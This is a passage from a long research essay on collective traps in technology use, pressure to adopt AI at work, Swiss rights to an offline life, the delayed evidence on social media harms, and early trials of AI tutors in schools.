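| **The student stays** | −$24 | about +$39 |
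| **The student leaves** | −$79 | $0 |

This student does better by staying whatever the others do. The same is true of everyone else, so they all end up at −$24 when they could all have had zero. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The figures are rough because they treat averages as if they belonged to one person, and because the students knew that not everyone the researchers asked to quit would do so.

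The reluctant student would happily leave if enough classmates left first, so a promise among friends could get her to leave. But the average user in the table would be tempted to break such a promise, because being one of the few still on TikTok is the best outcome for them. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that such people may enjoy having access to trends that others have lost. Both types seem to exist. About 28% of TikTok users wanted no payment to leave once others had been asked to, compared with 8% when leaving alone. A voluntary pact might hold for that 28%, but somebody would have to enforce it for the rest.

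#### How far to trust the result

The researchers would have gone ahead with a mass switch-off only if they had recruited two-thirds of the students at a university. They did not reach that target anywhere, so no campus switched off and they never learned what students would do if the target were met. They concede that their instructions may come close to being deceptive. The answers are still informative, because students in the Instagram and map experiments put the chance of a mass switch-off at about 45%, and those who thought it more likely were no less keen to be rid of the platform.

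Selection is a bigger problem, because only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and people who can't imagine a month without an app are the least likely to volunteer. Among the Instagram users who declined, 39% said they would prefer a world without the app, compared with 57% of those who agreed. The trap therefore looks smaller among students in general than in the table, though still large.

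The two measures also give conflicting results for TikTok. About 60% of users would pay to have it removed from campus for a month, but only 33% would prefer a world without it. Some of the 60% may have wanted only a temporary break shared with their classmates. The evidence of a trap looks stronger for Instagram, where 46% of users would pay and 57% would prefer a world without it.

The experiment also doesn't show that people who quit would lose friends or invitations. Students may overestimate what they'd miss. If they do, they would feel trapped even though they could do without the app, and better information might help some of them quit.

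Companies can gain from making non-users feel worse. On an iPhone, messages from Android phones appear in green bubbles rather than blue ones. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that this may increase iPhone sales without improving the phone, because teenagers want to avoid the stigma of green bubbles.

#### Chatbots

The experiment covered TikTok, Instagram and maps but not AI, though the same method would suit chatbots. Researchers could ask students how much they would need to be paid to give up ChatGPT for a term, and then how much they would pay or accept for their whole university to give it up. A trap is plausible where students compete for grades. If half the class uses AI to polish essays and the teacher comes to expect that polish, a student who writes without AI gets a lower mark for work that would have earned a good one in 2021.

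The survey evidence is mixed. Gottfried and colleagues at the Pew Research Center asked the half of American adults who don't use chatbots why not. Six in ten gave lack of interest as a major reason, ahead of worries about privacy and accuracy. Fewer than a third gave not knowing how to use them as a major reason. About seven in ten thought they were unlikely to start within a year, including 40% who said "not at all likely", while 5% thought it highly likely and 16% somewhat likely. These non-users seem unlike the students who didn't use TikTok, most of whom would have paid for it to disappear.

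This forecast fits recent experience, although people often misjudge what they will do in a year's time. ChatGPT use rose ten points between Pew's 2025 and 2026 polls, which means that roughly 15% of non-users took it up, near the 21% who now expect to start. (Pew changed its question between the two polls.) But the non-users are disproportionately old, and most people over 65 have no employer or teacher who might expect them to use it.

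Among adults under 30, the same survey found a pattern closer to Instagram's. They use chatbots more than older adults do, and they are also more likely to expect AI to harm both society and themselves. A collective trap would produce this combination of heavy use and dislike, but so would other things. For example, students might find a chatbot handy for homework while fearing that AI will take the jobs they are studying for.

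### When employers or rivals make it a condition

An employer can make a technology indispensable by requiring it. Someone who did their job well without AI last year may now lose a bonus or the job itself for refusing to use it, whether or not it improves the work.

The Global Recruiter's *6 in 10 US Companies Require Employees AI Use* (2025), a trade magazine article, reports on a survey of 1,295 American business leaders. In it, 58% said their companies required employees to use AI, 24% in every role and 34% only in some. One in ten of the companies with a requirement said they fired people who refused, or about 6% of all those surveyed.

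The 58% comes from a survey by AIResumeBuilder, a firm that gains when workers worry about keeping up with AI, and it conflicts with better data. *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp, 2026) reports a Gallup survey of 23,717 employees, of whom 41% said that their organisation had integrated AI at all. Some employees may not know that their company uses AI, but they would presumably know if they were required to use it. The Census Bureau estimates that only about a fifth of firms use AI. The true share of companies with a requirement must be well below 58%.

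Some large companies do require staff to use AI, though, and assess them on it. Rumage (2026), writing for the technology careers site Built In, describes employers who score AI use in performance reviews and expect employees to quantify the results. According to the newsletter AI Central (2026), the accounting firm KPMG is grading AI use in its 2026 reviews, Meta is assessing employees on their "AI-driven impact", and Amazon set a target of 80% weekly use for its internal AI coding tools.

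Amazon's target suggests that programmers can still do their work without AI tools, since managers would hardly need a target if they couldn't. But a programmer whose manager monitors the figure no longer has the option. A person can escape one employer's rule by changing jobs. People who refuse AI lose the income they had before only when most employers in their field have such rules, and few occupations are near that point, judging by how unevenly workers in the same job use AI.

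#### Rivals

Competition can push self-employed people to use AI even though they have no manager to order them to. For example, a translator who does ten pages a day at $30 a page earns $300 a day. If her rivals start using AI, they might do twenty pages a day and, competing with one another, cut the price to $15. They would still earn $300, but she would earn $150. Adopting AI as well would only bring her back to $300.

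To the translators this looks like the TikTok trap, because each of them has to use AI when the others do, and none of them has gained. But their customers now pay half as much. Getting rid of TikTok would mostly affect other students, who largely want it gone too, while getting rid of AI would double the price for everyone who needs a translation. A technology that people cannot refuse may therefore still be good for society as a whole. Evidence that workers feel forced to use AI would not by itself justify restricting it, but would be a better argument for helping the people the change leaves behind.

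### When it arrives inside something else

AI companies or their partners already run many of the products that people use, and can add AI to them overnight.

Search engines are the clearest case. Pew's survey found that 60% of American adults read the AI summaries that appear above search results, while 30% don't and 10% aren't sure. Only 49% use chatbots, so at least 11% of adults, or about a fifth of those who don't use chatbots, read AI summaries. The 10% who aren't sure also matter, because it is hard to decline something you don't recognise.

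Other answers to the same survey suggest that people come across AI in many places besides chatbots. Nearly four in ten adults think they interact with AI several times a day or more, but only 16% use chatbots that often. About a third own a smart speaker, and about a fifth have a doorbell with AI features.

An AI feature inside a search engine is as hard to avoid as the search engine itself, and few people could easily give up searching the web, but they can still do without the feature. As long as the ordinary links remain below the AI summary, someone who distrusts the summary can scroll past it in a second or two. Users would face a real loss if the company removed the links, or if the sites behind them closed because too few readers clicked through. Until then, a company can simply offer a switch that turns the feature off, which should cost far less than keeping a counter open for people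 who want to pay in cash.

### The right to an offline life

Switzerland has gone furthest in giving people legal protection against being forced to use a smartphone. In June 2023, voters in the canton of Geneva added a right to "digital integrity" to their constitution, intended to complement the rights to physical and mental integrity. The intergovernmental organisation International IDEA (2025) quotes the new Article 21A, which includes protection against misuse of personal data, "the right to an offline life and the right to be forgotten". Neuchâtel followed on November 24, 2024, with 91.51% in favour on a turnout of under 29%, according to The Swiss Times' *Neuchâtel enshrines the right to digital integrity* (2024). Swissinfo reported that the majority in Geneva was also above 90% and that the parties were almost unanimous in both cantons.

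In Zurich, by contrast, the cantonal government concluded that the canton should reject a similar proposal, for which the Pirate Party, which campaigns on digital rights, had gathered the signatures needed for a vote. The government first worked out what a right to an offline life would mean in practice. The state could still offer services online, but it would have to keep a way of using each of them without the internet. Passengers on the city's transport company would need to be able to look up timetables and buy tickets offline. Schools would have to let parents communicate with teachers offline, and universities would have to provide offline enrolment, exam registration and course materials. The canton would have to drop its electronic planning procedure and online grant applications.

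The Zurich Regierungsrat accepted that legislators can limit any basic right, for example so that children learn digital skills at school. But it thought saving money would rarely be a strong enough reason. The canton would therefore have to maintain parallel systems for almost everything it did, at a considerable cost that the government could not yet estimate. Supporters would say the right is meant to impose this cost, because the 50 drivers with coins lose out when nobody is obliged to pay for the coin meter.

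Federal law also limits the canton's power. It governs how private parties handle personal data, so the government concluded that the proposal could bind only cantonal and municipal authorities. IamExpat had reported that the proposal would guarantee access to bank accounts without the internet, among other things. But under the government's interpretation, private banks, car parks and employers could carry on as before.

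The Zurich cantonal parliament's *Kantonale Volksinitiative «Für ein Grundrecht auf digitale Integrität»* (2025) proposed a milder alternative: a right to use state services by analogue means, with exceptions that the law could specify. The parliamentary committee adopted it by eight votes to seven. The University of Fribourg's newsletter *Kantonale Volksabstimmungen vom 30. November 2025* (2025) records that the full parliament opposed the Pirate Party's version by 170 to 5 and backed its own by 100 to 75, while the government opposed both. Voters rejected the new basic right, as Immo-Invest's *Zurich readjusts housing and transport policy* (2025) reported. The contrast with Geneva and Neuchâtel, where over 90% voted in favour, may reflect politicians' advice as much as voters' own views, since hardly any party in those cantons had argued against.

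#### Would it work for AI?

In public services, part of the right to digital integrity already fits AI. Supporters in Neuchâtel wanted the state to keep offering a human contact in the administration, according to The Swiss Times' *Neuchâtel votes on the right to digital integrity*. An office that replaced its clerks with a chatbot would not meet that demand, whether people reached the chatbot by phone or by computer.

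A person can also be subject to AI without using it, for instance when software decides on their application for a benefit. Living offline doesn't prevent this, because an office can feed a paper form straight into an algorithm. The Zurich proposal included a separate right not to be judged by a machine. The government took it to cover only decisions that affect someone's basic rights and in which no human takes part. It thought that a public register of such systems, which it was already preparing, would provide a basis for this right. People can learn from a register that an algorithm decided their case, but it doesn't give them a human to decide it instead. The parliament went further in its alternative, proposing that a person and not only an algorithm should normally make decisions that restrict basic rights.

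None of these provisions addresses the strongest current pressures to use AI. A cantonal right against the state does not protect an employee whose review depends on AI use or a student whose classmates all use it, and it does not require a search company to provide an off switch. National law could reach private companies. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Swiss Federal Chancellery published Popular Initiative for Protection of Fundamental Rights* (2026), the Chancellery announced a popular initiative on March 2, 2026, for a new constitutional article on rights in the digital space. The article would require communication platforms, search engines and providers of AI systems that generate content to protect their users' basic rights. Its aim is to protect users rather than to let people do without these services, and a worker who wanted to refuse AI would still have to settle the matter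 with the employer.

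## What is known about smartphones and social media, and since when

The argument that smartphones are a precedent for AI depends on the claims that smartphones and social media harmed people, and that nobody established this until it was too late to change much. The second claim is better supported than the first. Good experiments took more than a decade to arrive, and they found average effects on users ranging from none to modest. There is stronger evidence that some users are seriously harmed, and the companies had part of it long before the public did.

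### Why the evidence took so long

Evidence lag is the time between a technology's wide use and sound evidence about its effects. Some lag is unavoidable. If heavy use at 12 makes someone depressed at 16, a researcher who starts work on launch day still has to wait four years. *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health* took much longer. It recruited 1,239 third-graders through Melbourne schools in 2012, surveyed them every year until 2022 and reported in June 2026, when they were in their twenties.

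Researchers also have few non-users left to compare with users. The share of American adults on social media rose from 5% in 2005 to 79% in 2019, according to the American Economic Association's *Social media and depression* (2022). The few teenagers who stay off it may have stricter parents, less money or fewer friends to message, and any of these could affect their mood whether or not the apps do.

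The platforms could have shortened the delay, because they can see what people do and can switch a feature on for some users and off for others. Outsiders mostly have to ask people how long they spend on their phones, and *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?*, a 2024 paper, calls such answers notoriously unreliable. The platforms later withdrew much of the access that academics had, as Belli described.

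Experiments could avoid some of these problems, but most have been too limited. *Effects of reducing screen media use on mental health*, which describes a planned trial with whole groups of friends, notes that many earlier trials were short and few included anyone under 18. Most also asked individuals to cut down while everyone around them carried on as usual.

### Facebook reaches the colleges

Facebook started at Harvard in February 2004 and was gradually extended to other American colleges before it opened to the general public in 2006, so some students got it much earlier than others. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) combines the dates on which Facebook reached 775 colleges with 17 waves of the National College Health Assessment, a large survey of students' health.

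Their method, which economists call difference-in-differences, compares changes instead of levels. Suppose College A scores 10 on a scale of distress and College B scores 8. A year later, after Facebook has reached A but not B, they score 11 and 8.5. A was more distressed to begin with, so the gap between the colleges isn't evidence of Facebook's effect. But distress rose by one point at A and only half a point at B, so an economist would attribute the extra half-point to Facebook.

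This comparison works only if both colleges would have worsened equally without Facebook, which is doubtful because places like Harvard got it first. Braghieri and colleagues therefore ran one version that let early and late colleges follow different steady trends, and another that compared students at the same college who had had access for different lengths of time.

Braghieri and colleagues found that Facebook's arrival raised an index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from the average, and a shift of 0.085 would move a student from the middle of a ranking of 100 to about 53rd. They equate the increase to 22% of the effect of losing a job, or to a rise in the share of students with depression from 25% to 27%, which is 200 more students at a college of 10,000.

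The effect was largest among students whose fixed traits, such as age and sex, made mental illness more likely, and more of these students received diagnoses and took antidepressants. It was also larger among students who lived off campus or did not belong to a fraternity or sorority. The economists think Facebook made it easier for students to compare their social lives unfavourably with other people's. They roughly calculate that Facebook explains about 24% of the rise in severe depression among college students over two decades, though they say this needs fairly strong assumptions.

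This is the best evidence on what happens when a social network reaches a whole community, but that network hardly resembles a modern one. *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), a critique on a statistics blog, points out that Facebook in those years had no feed of content and no general photo sharing. Later features might have made social comparison worse, or they might have changed the effect altogether by replacing classmates with strangers' videos. Braghieri and colleagues say that their estimates cannot show the effects of features added afterwards.

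Waiting for effects to appear explains only part of the delay. Facebook had reached every college in the study by 2006, and students had filled in the surveys in the surrounding years, yet the study did not appear in a journal until November 2022. Some of the methods for checking the result were new, but economists could have done much of the work a decade earlier.

### Paying people to stop

The earliest experiments on Facebook were too small and short to show much about the effects of years of use. In 2011, researchers had 63 college students look at a profile or a mirror for three minutes and measured their self-esteem. In 2014, others had 84 college women spend 20 minutes browsing Facebook or researching ocelots, then assessed their risk of eating disorders.

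*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) lists those studies in an appendix and reports a much more ambitious test. The researchers asked 2,844 Facebook users how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. They then randomly chose some of them to be paid for deactivating, and verified that those users did. The main analysis covered people who used Facebook for more than 15 minutes a day and were willing to deactivate for $102.

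People who deactivated Facebook spent less time online, including on other social media, and more time watching television alone and socialising with family and friends. They knew less about the news and were less politically polarised. Their well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations, almost exactly the size of the harm that Braghieri and colleagues found when Facebook arrived. They kept using Facebook less after the payments ended and put a lower price on it, but Allcott and colleagues calculated that it was still worth a great deal to its users. That calculation counts the fear of being left out as a benefit, and the collective trap experiment gives reason to doubt that it should.

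Psychologists have also tested daily limits, which are less demanding than quitting for a month. In a 2018 experiment, Melissa Hunt and colleagues asked undergraduates to limit Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat to ten minutes each per day for three weeks. Loneliness fell, as did depressive symptoms among students who had started with many. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, a trial at Iowa State University also found improvements after two weeks of a 30-minute daily limit.

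The largest recent attempt to repeat this failed. *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* (Dolan, 2026) describes four experiments by Abigail Bradley, Andrea Howard and colleagues at Carleton University in Canada, with more than 870 young adults. The first three, in late 2022, had 644 participants under 30, who sent in weekly screenshots of their iPhones' screen-time records. Some had to limit their three most-used social apps to 30 minutes a day, while others carried on as usual. One experiment also had a group with a three-hour limit, to check whether being monitored was enough to make people feel better.

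None of the limits improved mental health. But participants averaged nearly three hours a day on social media beforehand, and the groups with a 30-minute limit cut their use by only 12 to 29 minutes. In the fourth study, 1.7% of participants met the limit every day and more than half never met it, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Thinking Beyond the Limits of Screen Time*. The experiments are therefore good evidence that telling young adults to cut down does little for their mental health, but weaker evidence about the effect of two fewer hours a day, because hardly anyone cut back that much.

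### Taking the internet off the phone

Fewer researchers have tested phones themselves. In *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention* (2025), Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues asked 467 people to install an app that cut off all internet access on their phones for two weeks. They could still call, text and go online on a laptop. Half did this in the first two weeks of the trial and half in the next two, so each group served as a comparison for the other.

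In the first group, average screen time fell from 314 minutes a day to 161. Across both groups, mental health improved by 0.56 standard deviations, well-being by 0.45, and performance on a computer test of attention by 0.23. Participants reported spending more time with others in person, exercising and being in nature. Castelo and colleagues note that the effect on depressive symptoms was larger than the average effect of antidepressants, but caution that the antidepressant studies involved very different people and treatments.

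These figures are several times larger than the ones for Facebook, partly because they use different units. Castelo and colleagues divided the average improvement by how much improvements varied between people, while most studies divide it by how much people's scores vary. If scores vary by 10 points and improvements by 5, an average gain of 2.5 points is 0.5 on the first measure and 0.25 on the second. The researchers also texted participants four times a week to ask how they felt. On a scale of 1 to 10, the blocked group averaged 6.62 and the waiting group 6.02. On the usual measure, that difference is 0.33 standard deviations, still more than three times the Facebook effect.

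Compliance was low here too, with only 119 of the 467 participants keeping the block on for at least ten of the 14 days. Their mental health improved by 0.68, compared with 0.56 for everyone who completed the trial, so those who didn't comply must also have improved a good deal. A partial block may help, but participants knew which weeks were supposed to be good for them, and expecting to feel better may have caused some of the improvement.

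*3G Internet and Human Capital Development* (Jain and Stemper, 2025) applied the college study's approach to 82 countries, tracking the spread of 3G, the mobile network that first made internet use on phones practical for many people. It linked coverage maps from 2000 to 2018 to 2.5 million test scores. Where 3G arrived, more teenagers had smartphones, and scores in maths, reading and science fell by the equivalent of a quarter of a year of learning. Most of the losses were among weaker students. The study cannot separate the effect of social media from that of games, videos and everything else a fast connection brought.

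### Four-tenths of a percent

Most research has simply asked whether teenagers who use more technology feel worse. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, psychologists at Oxford, tried to settle this in 2019 with three large surveys covering 355,358 adolescents. Such surveys are hard to interpret because researchers can analyze them in so many ways. If a survey has five questions about technology, ten about well-being and four reasonable sets of background factors to adjust for, there are 200 possible analyses, and anyone looking for a worrying result will probably find one.

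Orben and Przybylski used specification curve analysis, which runs every reasonable combination of analysis choices and reports the full range of results. Technology use was associated with lower well-being but explained at most 0.4% of the differences in well-being between teenagers, as the University of Oxford reported in *Technology use explains at most 0.4% of adolescent wellbeing, new study finds* (2019). The link with lower well-being was 4.3 times as strong for bullying and 2.7 times as strong for marijuana. It was about as weak for regularly eating potatoes, which Cosmos reported in *Teen screen use as harmful as eating potatoes*. The published article judged the effects of technology use too small to justify a change of policy, while Orben wrote in her thesis chapter *Improving Transparency* that they were "probably" too small.

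A factor that explains only a small share of the variation can still be associated with a large risk for some people. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 teenagers, 50 use social media very heavily. Ten of those 50 are depressed, or one in five, compared with 95 of the other 950, or one in ten. Heavy users are twice as likely to be depressed, yet heavy use explains only about 0.5% of the variation in depression, because most depressed teenagers are not heavy users and most heavy users are not depressed. The potato comparison is arithmetically correct but is little help in judging the risk to those 50.

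In the Melbourne study, teenagers who used social media for more than two hours a day were more likely to have high depressive symptoms a year later than those who used it for under an hour. The difference was 6.3 in every 100 (uncertainty range 2.7 to 9.9), and the estimated risks were greatest at ages 12 and 13. But teenagers chose how long to spend on social media, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap even after adjustment.

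### Haidt and his critics

Candice Odgers, a developmental psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, reviewed Haidt's *The Anxious Generation* for *Nature* in 2024 and disputed its thesis about phones, social media and teenagers' mental health, according to Platformer's *Why social media bans are gaining steam*. She argues that when studies find a link over time, it is mostly because young people who are already struggling use social media more, or differently. For most teenagers, and boys especially, she sees no meaningful link, according to UC Irvine.

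Haidt's fullest reply is *Social media is harming adolescents* (Haidt and Rausch, 2026), a chapter of the 2026 World Happiness Report. Haidt and Rausch separate two questions that the public debate usually merges, whether social media is safe for a teenager today and whether its spread caused the rise in mental illness. They concede that the second is harder to answer.

Critics rely mainly on averages across whole populations. In 2023 the US National Academies of Sciences, which advise the government, reviewed the research and concluded that it did not show social media changing adolescents' health at the population level. Their report drew on an analysis by Jeff Hancock and colleagues that pooled 226 studies and found almost no correlation (0.01) between social media use and overall well-being. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, cited the report to the Senate in his company's defence.

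Haidt and Rausch reply that the average hides opposing effects. The same 226 studies show a correlation of 0.18 with anxiety and 0.13 with depression. Social media may make a girl more anxious while keeping her in closer touch with her friends, and adding the two effects together gives roughly zero. That makes sense for judging whether social media makes life worse overall, but not for finding a cause of anxiety disorders. Even a correlation of 0.18 explains only about 3% of the differences in anxiety.

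They also point to a British study of 10,904 14-year-olds, in which those who used social media for at least five hours a day were about twice as likely to meet the criteria for depression as those who used it for less than an hour. On whether use or depression comes first, they cite a large American cohort in which increases in use predicted later depression, while earlier anxiety and depression did not predict later use. They acknowledge that some other studies find effects in both directions.

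#### The trials, counted two ways

Both sides say the experimental evidence supports them. The psychologist Chris Ferguson pooled 27 experiments and found that cutting down on social media had an average benefit of 0.088 standard deviations, with an uncertainty range that included zero. Haidt and Rausch object that he mixed detoxes of a day or two, which can leave people irritable and craving their phones, with longer breaks. Other researchers split his data by length and found that interventions of under a week left people 0.175 worse off and longer ones left them 0.156 better off. Haidt and Rausch prefer a later analysis of 32 trials with 5,544 participants, which found benefits of 0.19 for depression and 0.28 for anxiety. But another analysis, covered by PsyPost, looked at trials in which people gave up social media completely and found no significant benefit for mood or life satisfaction,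 and no sign that longer breaks worked better.

The remaining dispute is often about how much an effect of around 0.2 standard deviations matters. Haidt and Rausch take a well-being scale with an average score of about 51 and a standard deviation of 7, on which a score below 41 suggests depression. If scores follow a bell curve, about 7.7% of people fall below 41. If everyone's score rose by 0.22 standard deviations, or about 1.5 points, that share would drop to 5%. A shift that few individuals would notice would therefore cut the number of probable cases by about a third. The calculation is correct, but it assumes that people near the cut-off gain as much as everyone else, and that an effect seen in volunteers after a few weeks would last in a whole population. The Carleton experiments, published after Haidt and Rausch's chapter, found no gain.

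Nearly all of this evidence comes from adults. ScienceBlog reports that Odgers's team looked at 40 randomised experiments on restricting social media and found that none included anyone under 16. This weakens Haidt's case for keeping children off social media, but it isn't evidence that social media is safe for them. In a British government pilot published in July 2026, families of 13- to 17-year-olds tried a 15-minute limit per app, a night-time curfew or removing the apps. In DSIT's *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026), many reported better sleep and calmer moods, but also feeling cut off from friends who were still online. The study relied on interviews, and its researchers say it was not designed to show cause and effect.

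That sense of being cut off matters for interpreting all the individual trials. If social media is a collective trap, an experiment on one person at a time will underestimate what a teenager would gain if everyone left. Other biases push the estimates up, because volunteers who know why they are giving something up may report the improvement they expect. Nobody yet knows which bias is larger.

#### Trends across countries

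Haidt's historical claim is harder to support outside the West. The Wellbeing Research Centre's *World Happiness Report 2026* (2026) found that life evaluations among under-25s in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand fell by almost one point on a ten-point scale in a decade. The average among young people in the rest of the world rose, although smartphones spread in most of those countries too. Haidt and Rausch cite a different survey, of 15-year-olds, in which life satisfaction fell in 40 of 47 countries and territories between 2015 and 2018. Even if that survey is the better guide, something besides phones must explain why young people fared so much worse in some countries than in others.

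Scientific bodies have not resolved the disagreement, and they have relied on largely different research. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026) compared three prominent reports on social media and adolescent mental health and found that they shared less than 1% of their sources (*Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*).

The two camps also disagree about which mistake would be worse, so people could agree on every figure and still disagree about policy. Haidt and Rausch ask readers to decide on what is more likely than not, as a civil jury does, because they think a child who waits until 16 for an account loses little. Odgers thinks such a child may lose a lot, including a place to see friends and, for some, a way to get away from adults who are harming them offline.

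### Who knew, and when

In September 2021, *The Wall Street Journal* began publishing the Facebook Files, based on thousands of pages of internal documents that a former employee, Frances Haugen, had taken from the company. In one internal study, one in three teenage girls said that Instagram made their body image issues worse, while 22% said it improved them. The study relied on the girls' own judgements of cause, so it was no better designed than many that academics had already published. But the public learned that the company had been studying the question and had kept the results private.

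Better evidence became public later, through a lawsuit in November 2025. In 2020 Meta had worked with Nielsen, a media measurement firm, on an experiment called Project Mercury, in which a random group of users deactivated Facebook for a week. By Meta's own summary, they reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The company called off further work, saying that the "existing media narrative" had tainted the result. This objection had some merit, since sceptics also raise it about volunteers who expect to feel better, but it was a poor reason to keep the result quiet. Allcott and colleagues had already published a longer trial with a similar result, so the concealment probably did little harm to science, but other internal research may have had no public equivalent.

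The table gives the main dates and the delay, rounded to whole years, since Facebook opened to everyone in September 2006, since Instagram launched in October 2010, and since the end of 2012, when about half of American adults had a smartphone. The end of 2012 is a reasonable date for wide use of social media on phones.

| Event | Date | Years after Facebook opened | Years after Instagram's launch | Years after wide use |
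|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small randomised study of Facebook (63 students) | 2011 | 5 | | |
| Hunt's trial of daily limits on three apps | 2018 | 12 | 8 | 6 |
| First version of the paid Facebook deactivation study | January 2019 | 12 | | 6 |
| Press reveals Facebook's internal research | September 2021 | 15 | 11 | 9 |
| Study of Facebook's arrival at colleges | November 2022 | 16 | | 10 |
| US Surgeon General's advisory on social media | May 2023 | 17 | 13 | 10 |
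| Trial blocking mobile internet on phones | February 2025 | | | 12 |
| Meta's 2020 experiment becomes public | November 2025 | 19 | | 13 |

If the trials of 2018 and 2019 count as the first sound evidence on social media, that evidence came about six years after social media was in wide use and twelve years after Facebook opened to the public. Measured from wide use, the lag for smartphones was about twice as long, because a large trial that checked whether people stayed off the mobile internet did not appear until almost 18 years after the first iPhone. There is still no comparable evidence for children under 16.

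Official warnings came even later. Vivek Murthy, then the US surgeon general, issued his advisory in 2023, more than four years after the first version of the deactivation study. Evidence was available during that time, so ignorance alone can't explain the delay. The advisory also cited the study of Facebook's arrival at colleges, so it relied partly on data about a website launched in 2004 to warn about current apps.

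The next large body of evidence will come from the restrictions themselves. Britain's planned age limit for social media, like the one already in force in Australia, will create the comparison group that research has lacked. *UK Study to Examine Social Media Ban's Impact on Teens* (Manga, 2026) reports that a study of more than 300,000 young people will examine the effects of the British limit. The results will arrive about two decades after Facebook opened to the public.

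### If the average harm is small

In speeches, the precedent argument is usually that social media damaged a generation and AI will damage the next one. This version depends on Haidt's historical claim, which remains possible but unproven. If the average effect is close to 0.09 standard deviations, as the Facebook studies suggest, this version loses most of its urgency.

A narrower version of the argument relies on harm to some users. In an internal survey of more than 200,000 Instagram users, 13% of those aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances on the platform in the past week. In 2022, staff at Snap, which runs Snapchat, knew of about 10,000 user reports a month of sextortion, in which someone threatens to share sexual images of the victim. Haidt and Rausch say they know of no researcher who denies that millions of adolescents experience harms of this kind every year.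 Some of the harassment would have happened elsewhere, and survey answers can be wrong, but it doesn't take a decade of research to see that there is a problem. The companies could count these reports as they came in, but they were slow to tell anyone outside. A rule requiring them to publish such counts from the start would have shortened that delay, whatever the effect of social media on the average teenager.

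Another version of the argument would hold even if social media turned out to be harmless. Around 2012, nobody could have known whether its average effect was zero, modest or severe. If the effect was modest, that was luck, and a society that adopts another technology without knowing its effects might not be lucky again. This version supports measuring effects early, but it does not by itself support bans or age limits, because not knowing whether a technology is harmful is not evidence that it is.

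The history of social media also suggests how to measure the effects of AI. The most informative study of Facebook was possible only because the company happened to let colleges in gradually, and no one was using the delay for research at the time. A company could deliberately release a product to randomly chosen schools or towns a year before the others and let independent researchers survey both. The drawback is that some people would get a useful product late, or a harmful one early. Mansfield et al. (2025) want researchers to correct the weaknesses of the work on social media before large numbers of studies on AI and children appear, but comparing people with and without a product is much easier while some people still don't have it.

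## What is known about the effects of AI tools

Sound evidence about generative AI has started to arrive years sooner than it did for social media. One of the first large randomised studies of AI in schools ran in the autumn of 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. The large trial that paid people to stay off Facebook ran 12 years after the site opened to the public. By the end of 2026, researchers had enough trials on learning to argue about them in detail. They know much less about the two effects that Haidt worries about most, emotional attachment to chatbots and what years of use do to people's own abilities.

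### Practice scores and test scores

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), by Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and colleagues, reports their 2023 study at a large high school in Turkey. According to PsyPost, nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes practised maths in four 90-minute sessions. One group had only textbooks and notes. Another had GPT Base, a program much like ordinary ChatGPT that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The rest had GPT Tutor, which the researchers had set up to give hints without revealing the answer.

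All the pupils then took a test without any AI. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that pupils with GPT Base solved 48% more practice problems than the textbook group but scored 17% worse on the test. Pupils with GPT Tutor solved 127% more than the textbook group and did about as well on the test.

If a typical pupil with a textbook solved 10 practice problems and scored 50 on the test, a GPT Base pupil would have solved about 15 and scored about 41, and a GPT Tutor pupil would have solved about 23 and scored about 50. A teacher who saw only the practice work would have thought both AI groups were well ahead. Bastani and colleagues think pupils used GPT-4 as a "crutch" and so missed the practice.

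Ordinary chatbots don't always have this effect. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates read about an unfamiliar topic and write a supervised essay on it, some with standard AI tools and some without. Students who had used AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on an unaided test straight afterwards, and the gain was still there a week later. Essay quality differed little between the two groups.

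The two results may both be right. Someone practising algebra learns by working through the steps, so a chatbot that does the steps removes that practice. Someone new to a topic mostly needs explanations, which a chatbot is good at. But this is a guess, because the students also differed in age and subject.

### AI tutors in ordinary classes

Three large trials published in 2026 tested AI tutors in normal teaching. One found a clear gain, one found a small gain that probably had little to do with AI, and one found a loss.

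The clear gain came from a trial in Sierra Leone that Google ran with an organisation called Fab AI, reported in their *Teaching with Gemini* (2026). They randomly chose half of 48 maths classes in 12 schools, with 1,763 pupils in all, to use Google's Gemini chatbot. For eight weeks, these classes used its Guided Learning feature, which mostly asks pupils leading questions, in two of their four weekly lessons. Pupils worked in pairs on a shared device, and the teacher opened and closed each lesson. An outside firm wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which classes had used Gemini.

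The Gemini classes improved by 0.26 standard deviations more than the others, with an uncertainty range from 0.03 to 0.49. That would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. Google and Fab AI equate this gain to 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra progress. The figure is large because the conversion uses a low benchmark, which implies that pupils in low- and middle-income countries typically gain only 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations a year.

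The trial doesn't separate the effect of the AI from that of the devices, pair work and fixed lesson structure that the Gemini classes also had. Google and Fab AI accept this and describe what they tested as a combination of teaching and technology. The AEA RCT Registry, where researchers log trials in advance, lists 1,423 pupils with results from both the start and the end of the trial, about a fifth fewer than enrolled. Stronger pupils gained much more. The effect grew by 0.195 for each standard deviation of prior ability, so a pupil one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45 and one the same distance below gained about 0.06.

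*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed pupils who were behind in maths at 18 Tennessee middle schools for two school years. The pupils already had a daily remedial session, and in randomly chosen grades they spent it on the practice website Khan Academy, where an AI tutor called Khanmigo was one click away. Other grades carried on as before, often with practice software that had no AI tutor.

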